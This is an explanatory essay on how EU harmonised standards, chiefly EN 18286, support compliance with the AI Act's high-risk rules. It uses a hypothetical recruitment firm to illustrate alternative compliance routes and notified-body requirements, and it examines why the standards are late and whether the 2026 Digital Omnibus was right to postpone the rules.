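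Suppose an authority receives complaints that the software ranks women lower than equally qualified men. The firm shows the authority its quality manual, test plans and complaint records, which follow EN 18286. The authority then has little reason to dispute the existence or structure of the testing procedures. But it can run its own tests on the rankings, and the firm cannot rely on a presumption of conformity to defend the results. If the disparity breaches EU law protecting fundamental rights, it may be a serious incident, which the firm would have to report within 15 days. Clause 9.5 of the draft repeats this deadline.

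### The technical file

The AI Act calls the technical file "technical documentation" and lists its minimum contents in Annex IV. The recruitment firm must describe the system and its intended purpose, how the firm built and tested it, the risk management and human oversight measures, and the plan for monitoring the system after sale. The file also includes a copy of the declaration of conformity and a list of the cited harmonised standards the firm applied in full or in part.

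The entry for EN 18286 should identify the 2026 edition and list the clauses the firm applied. The firm could also add a table, based on Annex ZA, that links each legal duty to the relevant clause, the firm's procedure and the records showing that staff followed it. An authority could then check a claim about, say, supplier assessments without reading the entire quality manual. The firm must keep both the manual and the technical file for ten years after it puts the system on the market.

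The file needs more explanation for each Section 2 requirement without a cited standard. The firm should describe its own solution and explain why it is sufficient. As a small firm, it may use a simplified form that the Commission has to provide. The form shortens the paperwork but does not lower the requirements.

Annex ZA in the draft covers only the first sentence of Article 11(1), on preparing the file before sale and keeping it current. The next part requires the file to demonstrate compliance and contain everything listed in Annex IV. A firm could therefore be presumed to have prepared and updated its file properly, but the file would not be presumed complete.

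### Does the presumption reach Article 17?

Read literally, Article 40(1) gives no presumption of conformity with Article 17, the main duty that EN 18286 covers. For high-risk AI systems, the presumption applies only to the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which contains Articles 8 to 15. Article 17 is in Section 3, with the other duties of providers. The first sentence of Article 11(1) is in Section 2, so this difficulty does not arise there.

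Other texts support the literal reading. In its 2025 standardisation request, the European Commission described the Article 40 presumption as applying to the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15. A note in the draft of EN 18286 places the AI Act's essential requirements in Section 2. The wording of Article 40(1) also fits product requirements better than duties on firms, since the AI system has to conform to the standard.

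According to Annex ZA of the draft, however, the presumption will cover the "essential requirements" in its table once the Commission cites the standard, and most rows in that table concern Article 17. But a standards committee cannot extend the effect of an EU regulation by writing an annex, and the Commission cannot do so by citing the standard, because an implementing decision cannot amend the law it implements. The citation does show that the Commission considers EN 18286 suitable for supporting Article 17.

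The Digital Omnibus further supports the broader reading. It added a subparagraph to Article 40(2) that requires the Commission to request standards or similar documents that help firms comply with the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I together. These are meant to facilitate "joint compliance and presumption of conformity" with the requirements or obligations in Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Parliament and the Council evidently thought that a standard could give a presumption of conformity with Section 3 duties, which include those in Article 17.

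The amendment changed the paragraph directly below Article 40(1) of the AI Act but left Article 40(1) itself as it was. The new text sets out what the Commission is to request and does not itself provide that following a standard creates a presumption. It also concerns AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those on toys and medical devices, while the recruitment system is high-risk under Annex III.

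For machinery, however, the same regulation requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, drawing on Section 2 and several other articles of the AI Act, including Article 17. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use standards cited under the AI Act to obtain the Machinery Regulation's presumption of conformity for the requirements those standards cover. If the Commission includes quality management in the added requirements, a machine builder could have a clearer legal basis for relying on EN 18286 than a recruitment firm.

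The amendment makes the broader reading plausible, but only a change to Article 40(1) or a ruling by the Court of Justice could settle the question. In practice, a national authority would probably hesitate to reject procedures that follow a standard the Commission requested, reviewed and cited for this purpose. But if the literal reading is correct, the authority has no duty to accept them, and following the standard is only good evidence of compliance. The recruitment firm can protect itself by explaining in its records how its procedures satisfy each point of Article 17(1). This should take little extra work, since Annex ZA already provides the structure.

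The draft's entry for Article 72 has a similar problem. That article is in Chapter IX, outside Sections 2 and 3, so the new wording in Article 40(2) does not cover it. A provider can still use clause 9.4 to organise its monitoring, but the case for a formal presumption is weaker than for Article 17.

### When a standard changes or loses its citation

When CEN or CENELEC revises a standard, the new edition gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it. The old edition continues to give the presumption until the Commission withdraws its reference to that edition. A firm that switches as soon as the new edition is published could lose the presumption for a time, even if the new text is stricter. When the Commission cites the new edition, it often sets a later date for withdrawing the old reference, so firms can rely on either edition until then.

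Changes can also take effect immediately. The European Commission (2024) amended its list of standards for medical devices in October 2024, and the decision entered into force on the day of publication. Firms have to check the lists carefully because the consolidated ones may include old entries. For example, the European Commission's *Summary of references of harmonised standards published in the Official Journal* (2024) for machinery contains references that the Commission had already withdrawn alongside those that still gave a presumption. The draft of EN 18286 warns users to check the latest list frequently and recommends that managers consider new and revised standards when they review the quality management system.

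For a physical product, the presumption usually depends on whether the reference was still in force when the manufacturer placed that particular item on the market. A toy that a shop bought from the manufacturer in March does not lose its presumption if the Commission withdraws the reference in June. Quality management is a continuing duty, so the recruitment firm probably could not rely on a withdrawn edition of EN 18286 for how it tests updates or handles complaints after the withdrawal. If the firm changed the software so much that the Act required a new conformity assessment, it would also need to check which standards the Commission cited at that point.

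The legal basis for citation may change as well. The proposal Adach describes would repeal Regulation 1025/2012, which Article 40(1) refers to. EU laws that replace older ones usually provide that references to the old law count as references to the new one. With such a clause, the repeal would not by itself end the presumption for standards the Commission has already cited.

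## How to comply without a harmonised standard

EN 18286 covers almost none of the AI Act's requirements for the AI system itself. Until the Commission cites more standards, a provider has to show in some other way that its system meets those requirements. It can document its own solution, draw on standards the Commission has not cited, follow common specifications if the Commission adopts any, or rely on its compliance with another EU law. It can also combine these, for example by using an international standard for bias testing and its own design for human oversight.

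### The provider's own solution

A provider that uses no cited standard must describe its own solutions in detail in the technical file. Point 7 of the European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the description to explain how the provider meets the requirements of Section 2 and to list any other standards or specifications it applied. Read literally, point 7 requires this description only from a provider that has applied no cited standard, but a provider that follows a standard for some requirements must still explain how it meets the rest.

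Other requirements in Annex IV apply to every provider but matter more without a standard. The provider must name the metrics it used for accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination, and explain why its performance metrics suit the system. It must state the system's accuracy for the specific groups on whom it will be used. The file must also contain the test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible.

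To show that its software is accurate enough under Article 15, the hypothetical Danish recruitment firm might ask experienced recruiters to assess 2,000 old applications. It could then count how often the software ranks a candidate too low for an interview the recruiters would have offered. In the file, the firm would report this error rate by sex and age group and explain why it considers the rate acceptable. It would also have to defend its test method and sample size, which a cited standard might have settled.

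In return, the firm can start work immediately and choose tests that fit its product. This most helps firms with new techniques, which a standard drafted over several years may not anticipate. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, providers may ignore harmonised standards and interpret the law themselves, with the help of books, guides or legal opinions. One such guide is the *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, for use until the standards are ready. It is not legally binding, so a firm that follows it still has to prove that its solution works.

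### International standards and ISO/IEC 42001

A recognised method is usually easier to defend than one the firm invented. The recruitment firm could use ISO/IEC TS 12791, which deals with unwanted bias in classification and regression, the kinds of machine learning that sort or score people. Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025), in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, expect it to inform later standards for the AI Act. If it does, the firm may be able to keep much of its testing when a harmonised standard arrives.

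Such expectations can be wrong. Zanon Diaz and his co-authors also expected ISO/IEC 42001 to become a harmonised standard. Yet according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office had indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the final text of the Act. The European Commission later ruled it unsuitable for the quality management duty in Article 17.

ISO/IEC 42001 and Article 17 of the AI Act require different things of a firm because their objectives differ. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation govern its AI in line with its own objectives. The organisation must consider effects on people but has considerable freedom to decide which risks to accept. The quality management system required by Article 17 must ensure that the provider complies with the Act, whatever the provider's other objectives. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives this mismatch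 as the reason for requesting a new standard, which became EN 18286.

ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001 also do not cover everything that Article 17 of the AI Act requires, according to slides from the British standards body BSI (*EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar*, 2026). Neither standard provides the required strategy for regulatory compliance, including conformity assessment. Article 17 also requires design controls and testing for each AI system, while ISO 9001 has only generic rules for making products.

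A firm that already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse much of the work. Annexes in the draft of EN 18286 map it to both ISO standards, so CMS expects most organisations to adapt their existing systems rather than rebuild them. But now that the Commission has cited EN 18286, a provider has little reason to rely on ISO/IEC 42001 alone for Article 17.

### Common specifications

Common specifications give the same kind of presumption of conformity as a cited standard. Under the European Commission's *Article 41*, the Commission must have requested a harmonised standard before it adopts any, and at least one of the following must be true:

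- None of the European standardisation organisations accepted the request.
- They did not deliver the standards by the deadline.
- The standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights concerns.
- The standards do not comply with the request.

In addition, the Commission must not have cited a standard that covers the relevant requirements, and must not expect to cite one within a reasonable period. Before preparing a draft, it must tell the member states' committee on standards that it considers these conditions met. It must then consult the Act's advisory forum, which includes industry, civil society and academia, and put the text to a committee of member states for a vote.

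*Recital 121* of the AI Act calls common specifications "an exceptional fall back solution". If a standard is late because it is technically complex, the Commission should take that into account before establishing common specifications, according to the recital's text on Springlex.

CEN and CENELEC missed their deadline, so one of the four grounds for adopting common specifications exists for the standards that are still outstanding. Whether the European Commission may adopt them then depends mainly on whether it expects to cite the standards within a "reasonable period", which the Act does not define. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications, and pointed to the value of standards that reflect a consensus among industry and society. It said it could issue guidance to fill the gaps instead. Guidance is easier to adopt but gives no presumption of conformity.

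Common specifications cannot fill every gap. For high-risk AI systems, Article 41 allows them only for the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III. If the Commission withdrew the citation of EN 18286, for instance, it could not use Article 41 to replace the standard's clauses on Article 17, which is outside that section.

Common specifications are in one respect less voluntary than harmonised standards. A provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution meets the requirements to a level "at least equivalent", whereas Article 40 imposes no such duty on a provider that ignores a harmonised standard. If a common specification required separate accuracy tests for each age group, the recruitment firm could use another method, but it would have to show that this method was as good at revealing a problem with older applicants. Without the specification, it would only have to show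 that its testing satisfied Article 15.

Common specifications may be short-lived. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard for the same requirements, it must repeal the corresponding parts of the specifications. A firm that had followed them would then have to switch to the standard or defend its existing solution. If a member state thinks a specification does not fully meet the legal requirements, it can ask the Commission to amend it.

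### Compliance with another EU law

A firm can sometimes reuse proof of compliance from a different law. The clearest case is Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, which applies to high-risk AI systems that are also digital products under that Act. If the product and the manufacturer's processes meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, the system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity covers them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) repeats this rule in a new Article 42(3) of the AI Act to make it more visible.

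Under the new paragraph, such systems "shall be deemed to comply", whereas Article 40 uses "presumed". This wording seems to leave less room for rebuttal, but an authority could still show that the product does not meet the Cyber Resilience Act in the first place. The rule does not cover accuracy or robustness, which Article 15 also requires. If JTC 21's cybersecurity standard is late, a provider might follow a standard cited under the Cyber Resilience Act and use the result for both laws. However, a firm that offers its software only as an online service may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, and then it cannot use this route.

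Article 42 already contained two other shortcuts. First, if a system is certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme whose reference the Commission has published in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that it meets the cybersecurity requirements the certificate covers. Second, if a provider trains and tests its system on data that reflect the setting where people will use it, authorities must presume that it meets Article 10(4), which requires the data to take account of that setting. The recruitment firm might benefit from the second if it used Danish applications for a product it sold only in Denmark, but it would still have to show that its data met the rest of Article 10, including the rules on bias.

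The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit the duty itself for AI in products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as those on toys and medical devices, where the product law already gives equivalent or higher protection. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which systems and duties are affected, and it may not lower the overall level of protection.

### When the choice brings in a notified body

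Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of the systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, such as recruitment software, assess conformity themselves whether or not they apply a harmonised standard. The Commission can change this rule and require notified bodies for these systems too.

Biometric systems, in point 1, are different. They include remote identification, the sorting of people into categories from biometric data, and emotion recognition. If a provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications to meet the Section 2 requirements, it can choose between assessing itself and using a notified body. Article 43(1) removes that choice in four cases:

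- No harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available.
- The provider has not applied the harmonised standard, or has applied only part of it.
- Common specifications exist in place of a missing standard, but the provider has not applied them.
- The Commission has cited the standard with a restriction. In this case the notified body is needed only for the restricted part.

The notified body examines both the quality management system and the technical documentation. If the police, immigration or asylum authorities or an EU institution will use the system, the market surveillance authority carries out this examination instead. Following EN 18286 is not enough to avoid an outside assessment, because the test in Article 43(1) concerns the requirements in Section 2. If the Commission has neither cited standards for those requirements nor adopted common specifications by December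 2027, every new biometric system will need an outside assessment.

For high-risk AI systems in products covered by Section A of Annex I to the AI Act, the conformity assessment procedure is the one in the relevant product law. Some of these laws, such as the one on toys, allow self-assessment only if the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer can use this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act.

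| System | Provider applies standards or common specifications covering all of Section 2 | Provider uses another route for some or all of Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric system (Annex III, point 1) | Self-assessment or notified body, as the provider chooses | Notified body |
| Other Annex III system | Self-assessment | Self-assessment |
| Annex I, Section A product whose law allows self-assessment only with harmonised standards | Self-assessment, if the manufacturer also applies the product standards | Notified body |
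| Annex I, Section A product whose law always requires a notified body | Notified body | Notified body |

Under these rules, a biometric firm that improves on a standard, for example with a better way to test for errors, may have to pay for an outside assessment. But it is reasonable to have an outsider check an untested method for identifying people in public places.

### A trial with emotion recognition

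Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tried to certify a system themselves without a harmonised standard. They rebuilt the emotion recognition model from an art installation in which a webcam reads a visitor's facial expression and a film changes in response. They assessed the model with a detailed questionnaire, or catalogue, from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue covers six aspects of trustworthy AI, but they assessed only reliability and fairness, partly for lack of time.

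The original model chose between anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right about 54% of the time. Accuracy doesn't measure confidence, and further tests showed that the model gave its chosen answer an average probability of only about 27%, barely above the 25% from an even split between the four emotions. Its entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, was 1.38, close to the maximum for four options of ln 4, or about 1.39.

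Autischer and colleagues then enlarged the network and added training images. They used software to label the faces by sex, race and age, because the original data had no such labels and they had been unable to test fairness without them. Accuracy rose to 68%, above their 60% target, and average confidence rose to 79%. Accuracy was 70% for women and 66% for men, and the largest gap between racial groups was just under eight percentage points, but accuracy for people aged 70 or over was only 46%. The researchers could not find more training images of older people, who were not the installation's main audience. They concluded that the system satisfied the catalogue on both reliability and fairness.

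The exercise improved the product, and a provider could also put most of this evidence in its technical file. The evidence shows what the data contained, how the provider tested the model and for whom the model works badly, all of which Annex IV requires.

It cannot show that the results are good enough for the AI Act. Neither the 60% target nor the acceptable gap between groups comes from the law, and an authority might reject both. The metrics are also open to dispute. Autischer and colleagues treat the rise in confidence as a sign of reliability, but a model that is 79% confident and right 68% of the time seems overconfident. An assessor might prefer to measure how closely confidence matches accuracy. A cited standard could settle which measure to use, but without one the provider has to argue for its choice.

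The researchers could not have completed the legal procedure alone either. Emotion recognition is in point 1 of Annex III, so without a harmonised standard or common specifications, Article 43(1) would require a notified body. The provider would also need a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the product after sale. Autischer and colleagues conclude that the catalogue helps prepare for a conformity assessment but does not replace one. The recruitment firm does not need a notified body, so it could use similar evidence in its own assessment.

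### Are harmonised standards voluntary in practice?

Regulation 1025/2012 defines standards as voluntary, but many lawyers doubt that firms have much choice. Verfassungsblog's *The Fall of The Great Paywall for EU Harmonised Standards* (2024) calls their use voluntary "at least in theory". Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money?* traces the Court of Justice's own doubts to *Fra.bo* (2012), in which a private German body had withdrawn an Italian firm's certificate for its copper pipe fittings. The firm could still legally sell the fittings in Germany, but almost all customers there bought certified ones, and the other way to prove compliance was too difficult and costly to be of much use. The Court held that the private body had to respect EU rules on the free movement of goods.

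That case concerned a German standard, but Advocate General Medina made a similar argument about harmonised standards in 2023. She called them de facto mandatory because manufacturers rely on them to prove compliance, according to Cooley's *EU Advocate General Argues That Harmonized Technical Standards Must Be Freely Available* (2023). An Advocate General's opinion advises the Court but does not bind it.

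The same pressures exist under the AI Act. Smith points out that other ways of demonstrating compliance are more complex and costly. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and custom tests over many products, while a firm with 60 employees may have only one. The firm also cannot know whether authorities in different countries will accept its reasoning. An employer buying recruitment software can rarely judge a provider's own solution, so it may ask for EN 18286 in its tender.

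These are good reasons to follow a standard, but being cheaper does not make it compulsory. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and Helsing, and call harmonised standards the cornerstone of "efficient" compliance, which is a weaker claim than that firms cannot comply without them. The recruitment firm can assess itself with or without the standard, so it has a real choice, though doing without is expensive. A biometric firm has much less choice, because doing without the standard also means paying a notified body and waiting for its decision.

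In the medical device sector, where the system is well established, manufacturers generally comply through harmonised standards, especially EN ISO 13485 on quality management and EN ISO 14971 on risk management, according to Zanon Diaz and colleagues. They often use other documents too, such as GAMP 5, an industry guide to validating automated systems, but mostly to supplement the harmonised standards.

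The start of the current Medical Device Regulation is better evidence that firms can manage without a citation. The Regulation began to apply in May 2021, but the Commission did not cite EN ISO 14971 under it until May 2022. Many older devices could stay on sale under their existing certificates, but makers of new devices had to meet the risk management requirements without a cited standard. They could still follow EN ISO 14971, which did not yet give a presumption of conformity but was an accepted method that the industry and its notified bodies knew well. AI providers are in a weaker position because, for most of the AI Act's requirements, no uncited standard is comparably accepted.

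## Why the AI Act's standards are late and what was done about it

The Commission requested standards for the AI Act on 22 May 2023 and cited the first one, EN 18286, on 14 October 2026. In the meantime, CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines, and Parliament and the Council postponed the high-risk rules. The other standards were still in development on 21 October 2026, according to *AI Act*, a European Parliament briefing on the law's timetable.

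### Two missed deadlines

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests standards in ten areas by April 2025 |
| 12 July 2024 | The final text of the AI Act appears in the Official Journal |
| September 2024 | CEN and CENELEC report significant delays |
| February 2025 | The Commission reviews all the drafts |
| April 2025 | The first deadline passes |
| 23 June 2025 | The Commission replaces the request (the new one is known as M/613) and sets a deadline of 31 August 2025 |
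| 31 August 2025 | The second deadline passes |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt measures to speed up the work |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk rules |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 |

The first deadline gave CEN and CENELEC 23 months. Harmonised standards take an average of 3.1 years to draft, so one requested in May 2023 would be ready in about July 2026, which is when EN 18286, the first AI Act standard, was ready. It was more than 14 months late but no slower than other harmonised standards, and most of the delay came from a deadline that was too short.

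The second deadline was even less realistic, because it fell ten weeks after the Commission set it and a public enquiry alone takes about twelve. CEN-CENELEC had already said in April 2025 that the work would extend into 2026 (Kroet, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). JTC 21 expected its first mature drafts to be ready for public consultation only in the last quarter of 2025, according to slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The same slides give the new deadline as August 2026, a year later than the date in the request. In practice, the request's new expiry date, 28 February 2027, gave the committee more time, because the Commission can accept a late standard until then.

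The Commission also made its first request while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act, so the committee spent almost 14 months drafting standards for an unfinished law. Once the final text appeared, fewer than ten months remained before the deadline. The Commission acknowledged the problem in the replacement request, which it issued partly to bring the required content into line with the final Act. Starting early may still have saved time, because subjects such as risk management and human oversight were in the bill from the beginning. But starting before the law was final made the original deadline a poor measure of how fast the committee worked.

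### What is still missing

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists JTC 21's major drafts as of July 2026. The table matches them to the ten areas in the Commission's request. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Area in the request | Main document | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited |
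| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Datasets | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | In development |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281, for computer vision only | In development |
| Robustness | No separate draft among the major ones | In development |
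| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

The sheet lists about half of the 35 documents that JTC 21 had in progress, so a draft on robustness may be among the others. "In development" covers everything from an early outline to a text awaiting its final vote. The drafts were at varying stages of maturity at JTC 21's plenary meeting in November 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

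By December 2026, three and a half years had passed since the first request for these standards, longer than the average drafting time. The more urgent problem is that the current request expires at the end of February 2027. A draft that entered its twelve-week public enquiry in early December 2026 would finish it just as the request expires. Any draft that had not reached the enquiry by then will probably need a third request. The Commission can issue one, as it issued the second in 2025, but it would have to repeat the consultations first.

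### The February 2025 review

The Commission's review of the drafts, two months before the first deadline, is the best evidence that the texts had problems as well as the timetable. Officials found faults in the standards' level of technical detail, the way they fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission has published only these categories, without naming drafts or counting defects. It also had an interest in blaming the delay on the drafts rather than on its own deadline. Still, its replacement request four months later contains detailed rules on the same points, which give some idea of what the officials were looking for.

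One group of rules concerns how the standards fit together. The standards for the ten areas must form a single system with common terms. The committee may not claim that a clause covers a legal requirement if the clause only refers to another standard that addresses it. The committee should also avoid chains of references, in which one standard refers to a second that refers to a third.

These rules save users from having to trace references across documents to find out what they must do, but they also make the drafts depend on one another. The risk management part of EN 18286, for example, depends on compliance with Article 9, which is the subject of prEN 18228. If the experts working on prEN 18228 change a key term or move a duty into another document, the experts on the other drafts may have to revise theirs too.

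### Why accuracy and robustness are hard to test

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the standard has to define in terms a provider can measure. The obvious measure, the share of correct answers, can be badly misleading.

Suppose recruiters would interview 50 out of 1,000 applicants for a job. A program that rejects everyone matches the recruiters' decision on 950 applicants, so it is 95% accurate, although it finds none of the 50. A second program selects 40 of the 50 and wrongly selects 60 others. It is right about 930 applicants, or 93%, so accuracy ranks it below the first program, even though the first is useless.

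The European Commission anticipated this problem. In its request, it defined accuracy as the system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed, and required that the standards not confuse this with "statistical accuracy", which is only one possible metric. This definition is sensible but harder to test. Somebody still has to decide whether missing ten good applicants is worse than interviewing 60 unsuitable ones, and that depends on the job, the employer and the applicants' right to fair treatment.

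The emotion recognition trial by Autischer and colleagues shows the difficulty of setting a numerical accuracy threshold. Their improved model beat its 60% accuracy target overall but fell well short of it for people aged 70 or over. It would therefore pass a standard that required 60% overall but fail one that required 60% in every age group. Neither requirement would suit both an art installation and a system that helps police question suspects, and the AI Act's standards have to work for both.

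JTC 21 can deal with this in two ways. It can write a general standard that sets out how providers should choose a metric, declare the level they achieve and check it. Such a standard fits every product, but two providers could follow it and reach very different levels of accuracy. Or it can write narrower standards with specific metrics for one kind of system, as it is doing for computer vision. Those are easier to test against, but the committee would need many of them. The request calls for the general rules and, "where justified", specific metrics. Officials reviewing a general draft could easily find too little technical detail in it, and experts from different industries might struggle to agree on more.

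Robustness is also hard to standardise. A high-risk AI system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, such as a CV with spelling mistakes or an unusual layout. A test could make 20 small changes to each CV and measure how much the ranking changes. But if the standard specified the changes, a provider could tune its software to cope with only those 20, and if it left the choice open, the provider could pick easy ones. A toymaker has less room to game a test, because a toy's eye that withstands a pull in the laboratory will withstand much the same pull at home.

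According to Smith, the Commission is asking for standards in areas where no state of the art exists yet. This is awkward for the committee because the request requires the standards to reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art, defined as consolidated findings accepted as good practice and not necessarily the latest experimental research. For some kinds of robustness test, there may be only experimental research.

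The order in which the standards have appeared fits this explanation. EN 18286, which came first, is mostly about procedures and could build on decades of experience with ISO 9001. But the standards for logging and cybersecurity are also late, even though engineers have much more practice in those areas. Difficulty of testing therefore explains why the standards for accuracy and robustness are late, but not why almost all the standards are late.

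### Consensus and inexperienced drafters

The other common explanation is the consensus process. People from more than 20 countries take part in JTC 21, and the Council of the EU's slides list the need to reconcile their views as one cause of the delay. Smith describes the committee as one of the largest and most diverse in memory in European standardisation. A large group takes longer to agree, especially when the wording will have legal effect.

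In the slides, the committee's secretariat also asked national standards bodies to ensure that their comments "reflect national consensus and are of high quality", which suggests that some comments fell short of this. When experts from one country send conflicting comments, the drafters have to answer each one, so the whole committee spends time on a disagreement that the country could have settled itself.

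Consensus alone cannot explain the delay, however, since EN 18286 went through the same committee under the same rules in about the average time. A standard can also be delayed without being novel. Smith points out that the revision of the cement standard EN 197-1 has been going on for more than a decade.

JTC 21 seems to have plenty of people but too few experienced drafters, although commentators often blame the delay on a shortage of experts. Interest in AI brought in many experts who had never worked on a standard. They had to learn the difference between "shall" and "should", and how to write a clause that an outsider can verify, while working to a deadline. The committee also spreads its people thinly by working on documents about environmental impact and the skills of AI ethicists, neither of which is among the ten areas the Commission requested.

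The European Commission has tried to help by giving CEN and CENELEC grants to hire outside experts where they lack technical knowledge. It says several of these grants have gone to the AI Act standards. A separate EU programme, StandICT, has paid more than €7 million to over 900 European experts working on all kinds of digital standards, an average of less than €8,000 each. That might cover travel and some working time, but not a senior engineer's salary for a year.

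Of these causes, the short deadline and the late legal text best explain the delay to EN 18286. For the other standards, the difficulty of the subject and the way the drafts depend on one another probably matter more, and inexperience made both worse. Nobody has published data that could separate these causes, such as how long each draft waited for comments or how often it went back for redrafting.

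### The October 2025 shortcut

Between 14 and 16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the two main ones. The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish the six most delayed drafts. They also allowed a draft to skip the formal vote if the national bodies approved it at the public enquiry.

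Unlike the normal procedure, this one lets a draft skip the vote even if the comments call for technical changes. The committee can publish the draft first and address the comments in the next version, which it starts work on immediately. This saves the eight weeks of the vote and, more importantly, the months it can take to answer hundreds of comments.

Both measures are open to serious objections. Working groups normally write the text, but here they receive the small group's finished drafts "for information and final comments", so an expert who disagrees with a basic choice has much less chance of changing it. This hurts consumer groups and small firms most, because they are less likely to have somebody in a small drafting group. The other measure could lead CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard with flaws that somebody has already pointed out. If a hospital showed during the enquiry that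 a robustness test misses a common fault in medical images, the flawed test could stay in the standard until the next edition. Meanwhile, a provider whose system passed the test could claim the presumption of conformity if the Commission cited the standard.

CEN-CENELEC answered that the measures are temporary, that every draft still goes to its working group, and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. These are real safeguards, though the enquiry is a weaker one if nobody has to act on the comments before publication. The Commission's assessment is probably the stronger check, because the Commission can refuse to cite a faulty standard or, as with EN 18031, restrict the citation. That would protect users, but it would give providers less of the certainty that the shortcut was meant to provide.

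The package has not yet achieved its aim. Only EN 18286 was ready by October 2026, and it went through the formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The committee had therefore produced no evidence by October of how well the fastest route, which skips that vote, works.

### From a conditional start to fixed dates

Under the original AI Act, most rules for high-risk systems would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to systems tied to Annex I products from 2 August 2027. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the Commission presented its proposal for the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. JTC 21 held its plenary in Copenhagen the same week, where Commission officials pressed it to deliver the overdue standards.

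The proposal tied the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support, such as common specifications or guidelines. Once the Commission decided that adequate support existed, the rules would have applied to Annex III systems after six months and to Annex I systems after twelve. If the Commission made no such decision in time, they would have applied anyway, from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

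A conditional start would have spared firms from having to comply before they knew how, but they could not have planned for it. The recruitment firm, for example, might have learned only in January that it had to comply by July. The condition would also have given private standards bodies considerable influence over when an EU law took effect. A company that wanted more time would have had a reason to argue in committee over every clause of a draft standard.

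Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and kept the outer dates. The Digital Omnibus, signed on 8 July 2026, applies the high-risk rules to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date for Annex III. According to Recital 40, the Commission should have support measures in place "in due time", but the rules will apply even if it does not.

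### Was postponement justified?

The recitals give two main reasons for the delay: the standards were not ready, and neither were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. Starting on time would have made compliance more expensive and might have led authorities in different countries to interpret the same requirement differently. In December 2024, Sven Stevenson of the Dutch data protection authority had already told Euronews that time was starting to run out.

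The argument is strongest for biometric systems. Without cited standards or common specifications, their providers must use a notified body. In August 2026, many would have had to look for one while member states were still setting up the system for designating these bodies, so a firm with a good product could have had no legal way to sell it.

The argument is weaker for most other Annex III systems, because their providers can assess their own systems without a standard. The recruitment firm would have faced higher costs and more uncertainty in August 2026, but it could have complied. Job applicants would then have had protection 16 months earlier against software that wrongly screens them out. Parliament and the Council could have limited the postponement to systems that needed an outside assessment. This would have been harder to administer, and firms would have argued about which group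 they were in, but it would have delayed fewer protections.

Postponement also has an effect beyond December 2027, because each month of delay adds to the number of systems exempt from the rules. Under Article 111(2), the rules generally do not apply to a system that is already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that a provider that has lawfully sold a single unit of a model before the start date can keep selling identical units afterwards without complying. Recruitment software changes often and may lose the exemption quickly, but a provider of a medical device could sell the same design for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

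Some critics object for the opposite reason, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, takes this view and thinks the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes, so that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". On this view, the delay doesn't help firms that will face the same excessive requirements later. But if the main problem is that firms do not know how to meet the requirements, more time does help, provided the standards are finished in that time.

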